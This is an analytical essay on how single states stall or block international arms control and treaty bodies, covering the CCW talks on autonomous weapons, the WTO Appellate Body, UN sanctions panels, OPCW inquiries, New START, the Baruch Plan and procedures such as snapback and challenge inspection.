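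In 2023 the members told the experts to "consider and formulate", by consensus, the elements of an instrument, but left open what kind of instrument it would be. The Dutch chair produced a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

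The experts' mandate ended in September 2026. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), they reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called their report "heavily watered-down". He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the November conference is the most detailed.

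In the UN General Assembly that October, 163 states backed negotiations, more than the whole membership of the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against, and China was among the nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The American position followed from the Trump administration's wider policy. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the administration promised that the United States would dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

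#### The agenda dispute

Before the review conference, the CCW's members had two smaller meetings about mines and unexploded munitions, on 12 and 13 November. Both ended without an agenda. Russia would accept one only if observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. The EU had attended as an observer since 1995 and had often used its time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the Russian demand "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected.

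Russia raised the same objection when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and the members could not adopt an agenda. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the meeting before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. Russia's delegate told him he could count on the country's "full, positive and constructive support".

The delegates talked informally and behind closed doors for much of the week. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the talks ended, described the Russians spending Thursday on changes to the draft report, some of them to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

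#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The members had several plans to choose from. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. A clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within one year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. France sought a compromise combining binding and non-binding provisions.

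The table follows the wording through Løvold's account.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
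| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The mandate they adopted that morning was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

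By 2:00 the majority had given up any guarantee that the result would be binding, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This looks like stalling, because Russia's objections continued after others had tried to meet them.

Accounts differ on how many governments opposed negotiations along with Russia. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reported that one diplomat told the news agency AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, while Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) named the United States and Israel as well as Russia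 as the main opponents of a binding result. The General Assembly's vote recorded every government's position, but in Geneva a government that disliked the majority's text could stay silent as long as Russia objected.

#### What the mandate is worth

Afterwards, accounts differed on whether negotiations had begun. ABC Color reported that the members had opened formal negotiations, while Løvold wrote that they had failed to. In a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument". An ambiguous verb can be useful because it lets each delegation describe what it accepted in its own terms.

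Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, defended the result as an achievement but regretted that procedural disputes had prevented a review of how members were carrying out the convention, according to A News. The Red Cross said that governments had missed an opportunity. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch complained that they had not set out the steps for adopting new rules, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle.

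The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which only let the experts formulate elements of an instrument. They are now to produce the instrument itself and may recommend that it become a binding protocol. A mandate with a weaker verb can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. The CCW's 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, which is binding, also began with a mandate for an "instrument" of unstated legal status.

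But the cybercrime committee had a mandate for a convention and could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. In 2003 the major powers were willing to accept the protocol. The experts on autonomous weapons have neither advantage, and Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028. Critics are right that the experts' mandate gives opponents no new reason to agree, but it does give the majority a chance to finish a full text, which they could use elsewhere if the CCW fails again.

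### Do talks stall without a permanent forum?

The Biological Weapons Convention gives some evidence that temporary forums do no better than permanent ones, which suggests that permanence did not cause the delay. The convention has no inspectors and no permanent body to verify compliance, and in 1994 its members set up a temporary group to negotiate a protocol that would create both. The proposed organisation would have collected declarations, visited laboratories and investigated suspected breaches.

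After six years of talks, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft in spring 2001. The American delegation rejected it on 25 July. It argued that visits to laboratories would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. It also argued that no redrafting could solve these problems. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The other members suspended the conference for a year to avoid an open failure, and the group never met again.

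The Americans had openly objected to the whole text, so this was closer to a refusal than to procedural stalling. The temporary group still worked by consensus, and several other governments that disliked parts of the draft did not have to say whether they would have accepted it. Supporters could have taken the text elsewhere but chose not to, because inspections that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have missed much of what they were meant to check.

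Members tried again in 2022, when they set up the working group and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In August 2026, with one session left, its draft report was in its seventh revision and still unfinished. A quarter of a century after the protocol failed, deadlock still keeps the convention from having a standing verification body.

The NPT's review conferences are also temporary, and they too have often failed. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone rejected the final draft, over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its forces had seized. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail.

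Unlike members of the Conference on Disarmament, NPT members have rules of procedure that allow a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance if they first seek consensus and fail. They have never adopted a final document over an objection, because its value lies in the nuclear powers' acceptance, and a majority vote could not make Washington or Moscow carry out a disarmament commitment.

The prospect of a vote did help to extend the NPT in 1995. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, after which a simple majority of its members could extend it indefinitely. More than 100 governments sponsored a resolution for indefinite extension, so opponents could see that they would lose a vote, and the conference approved the extension without one. But the nuclear powers strongly favoured the extension, so the majority did not have to overcome their resistance.

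In these cases, talks stalled in both temporary and permanent forums, mostly because a government whose participation mattered did not want the proposed rule. This is evidence against permanent forums being the main cause of deadlock. But a permanent forum may still prolong a deadlock by giving the other governments a reason to keep waiting.

### Leaving to write the treaty elsewhere

Governments have twice stopped waiting for the CCW and taken a subject elsewhere. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only governments that wanted a ban joined the drafting as full participants, and the final conference, in Oslo, could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for several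 changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States did not sign, but 122 governments did.

Norway did the same with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's members failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006. In May 2008 in Dublin, 107 governments adopted a ban. Each treaty took less than two years from the invitation to the final text, whereas the CCW's members have talked about autonomous weapons for twelve years.

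Both treaties changed what their members did. Governments that joined the mine ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has nearly stopped. Many of the countries with the worst mine problems joined, so the treaty could help them even without the great powers.

But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of both treaties. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine, and the invasion led its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026, because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Swissinfo counted these withdrawals among the recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was legal because neither country had joined the ban on them.

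Leaving also made a later compromise in the CCW harder. In 2011 its members considered a weaker protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it and said it would cover a large part of the American stockpile. About 50 governments, most of them members of the stricter treaty, rejected the text because they thought it would legitimise the newer weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so their refusal blocked the protocol. This protected the stricter treaty's standard but left the countries with the biggest stockpiles under no new limit.

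Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have considered negotiating outside the CCW since at least 2021. That year, Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners thought a separate process might be necessary, and some told Fortune (2021) that the CCW's failure was the best opportunity in years for effective action. Governments have since moved some of the discussion to the General Assembly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that by 2025 it had spread from Geneva to New York. But governments have not started to negotiate a treaty there, and in 2023 and 2026 they accepted new mandates in Geneva. Just before the November conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munition treaties.

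The CCW has probably contributed to this delay. Each new mandate has brought just enough progress to make leaving look premature, and the latest gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028. They may also be waiting because the countries most opposed to binding rules are among those developing the weapons. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel could still stop most other countries from buying or building autonomous weapons, and might make their use less acceptable. But it would not restrain those three, and the Baltic states' departure from the mine treaty suggests that members that border one of them might leave.

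## How can one state stop a body that already works?

Russia could hold up the talks on autonomous weapons because any new rule needed its consent. A hostile member would have to persuade the others to abolish a body that already inspects, reports or gives rulings. But the body still needs filled posts, a current mandate, members who attend, and money, and a single government can sometimes withhold one of these without any vote on the body's rules.

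### Refusing to appoint judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of international trade, opened in 1995 with unusually strong protection against vetoes. Under the earlier trade agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* replaced this with reverse consensus. A panel, usually of three experts, hears a complaint, and the members must adopt its report within 60 days unless one of the parties appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Reverse consensus also protected the rulings of the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal.

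Reverse consensus also limits how long a government can delay a panel on a complaint. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States can block the request only once. If Brazil puts it on the agenda again, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including Brazil, opposes it.

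However, the members appointed the appeal judges by ordinary consensus. Judges served four-year terms and could serve a second. The treaty requires vacancies to be filled "as they arise", but has no rule for what happens if one member refuses. In 2016 the Obama administration opposed a second term for a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, because it disliked rulings he had helped to write. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, and a case required three. That judge's term ended a year later.

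Panels still hear complaints, but a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges. The members cannot consider the panel's report until the appeal is over, which can't happen without judges. Reverse consensus still applies to any ruling that reaches the members, but a losing government can now prevent that with what trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. The WTO's legal director, Jorge Castro, put the number of such appeals at 25 in September 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

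Beyond the cases it lost, the United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The treaty does forbid rulings that add to members' obligations. Members can overrule a legal interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they had never done so. A government that objected to a whole line of rulings therefore had few ways to stop it, and the rule that made rulings so hard to block may have made blocking the judges' appointments more attractive.

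At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members that the WTO start choosing new judges for its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd time the group had made the proposal. The United States again refused, saying it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while members were still discussing reform.

Some governments have built a substitute. According to *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, 19 founding participants, counting the European Union as one, promised each other in April 2020 not to appeal to the empty body and to use arbitrators instead, which the WTO's rules already allowed. By March 2026 their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement covered 61 WTO members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the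 WTO's director general, argued that the number of appeals was the wrong measure, because the main benefit was that participants had given up appealing to the empty body. That is fair, but the United States has not joined, and a government that wants to be able to escape a ruling has no reason to join.

Okonjo-Iweala also rejects the idea that the whole system has stopped working. Members had brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and some losing governments accept the panel's report or settle. But that is about eight cases a year over almost seven years, compared with an average of more than 20 a year in the WTO's first 25 years. Governments may have had other reasons to file fewer complaints, though some cases must seem not worth bringing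 when the loser may escape the ruling.

### Letting a mandate run out

UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date. Lifting them would take a Security Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. In 2009 the Council also created an eight-member panel of experts to report on breaches of the sanctions. But the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, so any permanent member could end the panel by vetoing the renewal.

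On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the extension and China abstained (Security Council Report, 2024). The panel closed a month later. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the panel had "no added value" (China Daily, 2024). Russia had also wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal, which would have let it end those too. Western governments accused Moscow of protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Russia had repeatedly agreed to the monitoring before (Lederer, 2024).

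That October, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. No vote in the Security Council can end its work. The team's report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans sent abroad by their government were working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, most of which the North Korean state took.

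Those wide ranges suggest how hard it is to do this work from outside. The team relies on public sources and on information from its member governments, and says it cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses. Nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, which are not members of the team. The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, who often disagreed with the others, but its findings were harder to dismiss as the work of one side. North Korea called the new team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). To answer this kind of criticism, the team sent advance notice to 35 countries and printed replies that contained new information.

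The eleven governments do not regard their team as an adequate replacement for the UN panel. In their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, they asked the Security Council to restore the panel in its old form.

### One inquiry under two voting rules

Investigations of chemical attacks in Syria allow a closer comparison, because two bodies with different voting rules took on almost the same task.

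Inspectors from the chemical weapons organisation, the OPCW, could at first establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 it concluded that the government had also released the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people.

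Russia, Syria's ally, said that the investigators had not visited the site and that their methods were poor. It vetoed a renewal of the inquiry's mandate two days before the sarin report came out, and vetoed a second renewal on 16 November. Japan then proposed a 30-day extension to give the Council time to find a compromise. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it on 17 November, and the inquiry ended.

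Britain and its allies took the task of identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. Calling a special session of the conference requires the support of one third of the members, and the decision itself needed two thirds of the votes. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's secretariat. Russia would have needed 42 votes against those 82 to defeat the decision.

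| | Joint UN-OPCW inquiry | OPCW's own team |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | Security Council, 2015 | Conference of OPCW members, 2018 |
| Votes needed | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Two thirds of votes for or against |
| Mandate | About one year, then renewal | No end date |
| Last vote on its mandate | 12 of 15 in favour; mandate ended | 82 of 106 in favour; team created |

Russia argued that the members had given the organisation a power that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not contain, and that they should have amended the treaty instead. The objection was serious because Russia could have blocked an amendment. The majority replied that identifying who broke the ban was part of implementing it. Russia and its allies then tried to stop the team by opposing the budget, but the conference approved it in November 2018 by 99 votes to 27.

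In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on Ltamenah in 2017. The report led to the OPCW council's demands that year and the suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021. Majority voting kept the investigation going after the move to the OPCW, but the Assad government refused to deal with the team, and the OPCW cannot punish attacks with economic sanctions as the Security Council can.

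### Staying away

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission, a successor to the SCC, had to meet at least twice a year unless both governments agreed otherwise. It met regularly for a decade, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its members settled technical questions about inspections and data.

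Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The commission held its last session in October 2021. The two governments planned to discuss resuming inspections at another session in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called it off the day before. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits.

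A two-member commission cannot meet if one member stays away. Absence therefore blocks decisions as effectively as a veto, and it also prevents the other side from raising its complaint in person. In larger bodies, absence usually makes it harder for a state to block decisions. The WTO counts only the members present when it decides whether it has consensus, so an absent government cannot object. When the Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council in 1950, the other members used its absence to authorise the defence of South Korea.

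New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On the day the treaty expired, the American and Russian armed forces agreed to restore a high-level dialogue that had stopped in 2021, but the dialogue had no treaty to oversee.

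Talks on a replacement were slow to start. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, as published by Global Times (2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*), sets no date for the dialogue and creates no body to hold it. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang (*Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*). But China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts limits of its own.

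The commission's absence probably did not cause New START to fail. The war in Ukraine had already destroyed the political support that Podvig and Woolf consider the main condition for resolving disputes under such treaties. The treaty's limits lasted more than four years after the commission's last session, with compliance resting on Russia's word and checked by whatever American intelligence could see from outside.

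A commission can also stop meeting without any state walking out. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a Special Verification Commission, which had to meet whenever either side asked. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and after a session in October 2003 the commission did not meet for 13 years. The United States raised its suspicions about a new Russian cruise missile through diplomatic channels in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. The commission took up the dispute only in November 2016. It met once more, in December 2017, without resolving anything, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Earlier sessions might not have changed Russia's position, but by November 2016 both governments had been defending their positions in public for two years.

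The American and Chinese armed forces have been more successful at restarting their talks. Under a 1998 agreement, their officers meet to discuss how ships and aircraft can avoid dangerous encounters. China suspended these talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In November 2026 the two sides met in Shanghai while their presidents were in Shenzhen, and agreed on an agenda for the 2027 meetings. The Chinese navy called the exchanges "candid, practical and constructive" in a statement carried by Arab News (2026).

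The 1998 agreement was still in place, so the officers could meet again without their governments negotiating a new one, which is a real advantage of a standing arrangement. But China had chosen to cancel these talks because it could show its anger that way with little harm to itself, and the officers could not meet at a time when an accident at sea would have been especially dangerous.

### Withholding money

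In August 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the nuclear test ban treaty, announced that it would withhold part of the US contribution to the CTBTO, the largest of any country. The United States kept paying for the monitoring stations, whose data it used, but stopped funding or taking part in the preparations for on-site inspections.

A member can weaken one function of a body and keep the others by withholding money. The US withholding did less damage than it might have, because the amount was a small share of the budget and the other signatories continued the work. They held a large practice inspection in Kazakhstan in 2008, and the Obama administration later resumed the payments and the work. If the United States had withheld its whole contribution, the commission would probably have had to delay building stations.

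A state can also use money to reinforce another kind of pressure. According to Kanth (2025), in *US again blocks appointment of Appellate Body members at WTO*, the United States blocked funds for the WTO's Appellate Body in December 2019, the month the body became unable to hear new appeals. Washington did this through its say over the WTO's budget, rather than by failing to pay its own share.

Under many treaties, a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote. This is a weak threat to a government that cares more about stopping the body than about voting in it. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after it admitted Palestine in 2011. The United States lost its vote in 2013 and did not start paying again until 2023.

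### What a treaty text can prevent

Blocked appointments are the easiest of these problems to solve on paper. If the parties to a WTO dispute cannot agree within 20 days on who should sit on a panel, either can ask the director general to choose. The negotiators wrote no such clause for the Appellate Body. Judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stay in office until their successors arrive, and a similar rule would have kept the appeal judges at work after 2019. The United States might then have ignored their rulings or left the WTO, but it could not have stopped other members' appeals.

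A treaty's members can also set up an inquiry with no end date, as the OPCW's did in 2018, but it is hard to get reluctant governments to agree to this. Russia voted for the joint inquiry in 2015 and for the North Korea panel year after year, perhaps partly because each mandate would expire. If the other members of the Security Council had insisted on permanent mandates, Russia might have vetoed the bodies at the start, and there would have been no findings.

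When a state tries to stop a body by restricting its money, the voting rule on the budget matters most. If the budget can pass by majority, the other members can overrule a state that wants to cut off an activity, as they did over the Syria team. A reserve fund can cover a late payment, but no clause can force a government to pay, so a body that gets a quarter of its income from one member remains vulnerable if that member stops paying.

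A state's absence is hardest to prevent when a treaty has only two members. Negotiators can require the two governments to exchange data without waiting for a meeting, as New START did. But Russia stopped sending its data in 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty also required two sessions a year, but this was no more effective, because there was no third member to hold a session without Russia.

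## Can the veto be designed away, and do powerful states accept it?

In June 1946, the United States proposed an arms control body that no single government could block. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the new UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an International Atomic Development Authority (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. It would keep reviewing which work counted as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch thought this control would make cheating easy to spot, because any government that had its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules.

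Baruch also wanted punishment to be swift, certain, and not subject to veto in the Security Council. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which he thought left too little time for debate.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days by proposing an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. Only the United States had any stocks. On 24 July Gromyko said that his government would not accept the American plan. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the Authority would have decided by majority vote,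 and it is right that the United States could count on a majority in the UN of 1946.

The Atomic Energy Commission consisted of the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. On 30 December 1946 it endorsed the main points of the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in June 1948. The commission stopped work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet nuclear test, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

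Some people blamed the veto clause from the start. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The clause went well beyond the State Department study on which Baruch had based most of his plan. Dean Acheson, who had led that study, expected it to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance and thought it would achieve nothing anyway. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. There was also some room for compromise, since in December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no state should be able to veto the daily work of international inspectors.

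The evidence for deeper mistrust is stronger. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the UN talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. They objected to foreign control of Soviet mines and factories as well as to the loss of the veto. They also objected to the United States keeping its bombs until the control system was working. The Americans were no more trusting, and tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 while the talks were going on. Dropping the veto clause would have removed one Soviet objection, but the others would probably still have sunk the plan.

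### Three procedures that reverse the default

Later negotiators seldom tried to abolish a veto outright. They have had more success changing the default outcome, so that a government has to win votes to block something. Reverse consensus in trade disputes is an extreme version. The table shows three other examples.

| Procedure | What happens if members decide nothing | What it takes to prevent this |
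|---|---|---|
| Snapback, 2015 Iran deal | Old UN sanctions return after 30 days | 9 of 15 Security Council votes, with no permanent member against |
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors go to the site | 31 of 41 council members voting to stop them within 12 hours |
| Tacit acceptance, main treaty on pollution from ships | A rule that members have adopted takes effect, usually after 16 months or more | Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant fleet |

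### Snapback and the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its standing body, the Joint Commission, had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

The commission worked mostly by consensus, with an exception for inspections. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days on access to a suspicious site, any five members could set out within another seven days what Iran had to do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The four Western governments and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other Western members were one vote short of the five they needed.

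Snapback was for more serious complaints, and it worked as follows:

1. A member that thought another was breaking the deal complained to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. The complaint could then go to the foreign ministers for 15 days, to a three-person advisory board for a non-binding opinion, or to both at once.
3. The commission had five more days to consider the board's opinion.
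4. If the complaining government was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The members could extend the first two deadlines only by consensus, so the accused government could not delay the process on its own. The process would take about 65 days from complaint to sanctions.

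The permanent members kept their vetoes, but the Council now voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Any one of them could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to keep the relief in place.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. The Council's president then had to put a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief to a vote (UN News, 2025). The resolution failed on 19 September, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions (United Nations meeting record). It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. Only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them (United Nations, 2025). The sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York the next day, 27 September (Reuters, *Russian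 and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN*, 2025).

The Security Council never voted on whether Iran was in breach, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported that the Council had acted after determining that it was. The three European governments made the accusation, and the sanctions returned because the Council did not agree to keep them lifted. This made the procedure fast but gave opponents a reason to call the result illegitimate.

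Russia and its allies argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback because they had not kept their side of the deal, according to The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025). They also argued that the Europeans had skipped part of the dispute procedure, which the three governments had begun in January 2020 but never completed. On 18 October 2025, the day the Council's 2015 resolution was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that it had expired and that the sanctions had not legally returned.

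The United States had faced a similar problem in 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said the United States no longer had that right, and almost no other government treated the sanctions as restored. Although snapback doesn't require a majority vote, it works only if governments accept that it was validly triggered.

In 2025 many more governments recognised the sanctions, so snapback had a real effect. But UN sanctions work only if governments apply them at their own borders, ports and banks, and Russia and China are among the countries most able to sell Iran weapons. The restored resolutions also provide for a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions. Such committees work by consensus, so Russia and China can obstruct its work too.

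Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group told The National that this split might help stability, because Iran might have less reason to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if it and its partners refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. That would limit the damage, but only because the sanctions were weaker than their supporters wanted.

Governments could also carry out the snapback threat only once, because the deal allowed Iran to stop keeping its commitments if the sanctions returned. By 2025 there was little left to lose, because Iran had gradually abandoned those commitments after the American withdrawal, as Prothom Alo's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose Iran nuclear sanctions* recounted. The Europeans might have hesitated to use snapback if the agreement had still been working.

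### Challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

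The secretariat notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The state then has up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them inside the site's boundary, where they can stay for 84 hours. The state can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and negotiate over which rooms they enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in other ways. A state determined to cheat could use those days to hide evidence, although chemical traces can be hard to remove.

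The test ban treaty uses the opposite default from the chemical weapons procedure, under which an abstention helps an inspection go ahead. If the test ban treaty were in force, an inspection would need 30 favourable votes on a council of 51, so an abstention would count against the inspection.

No member has requested a challenge inspection. The United States has formally accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention but has not asked for an inspection of either. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and helped the accused. It may also face a demand to inspect its own territory in return.

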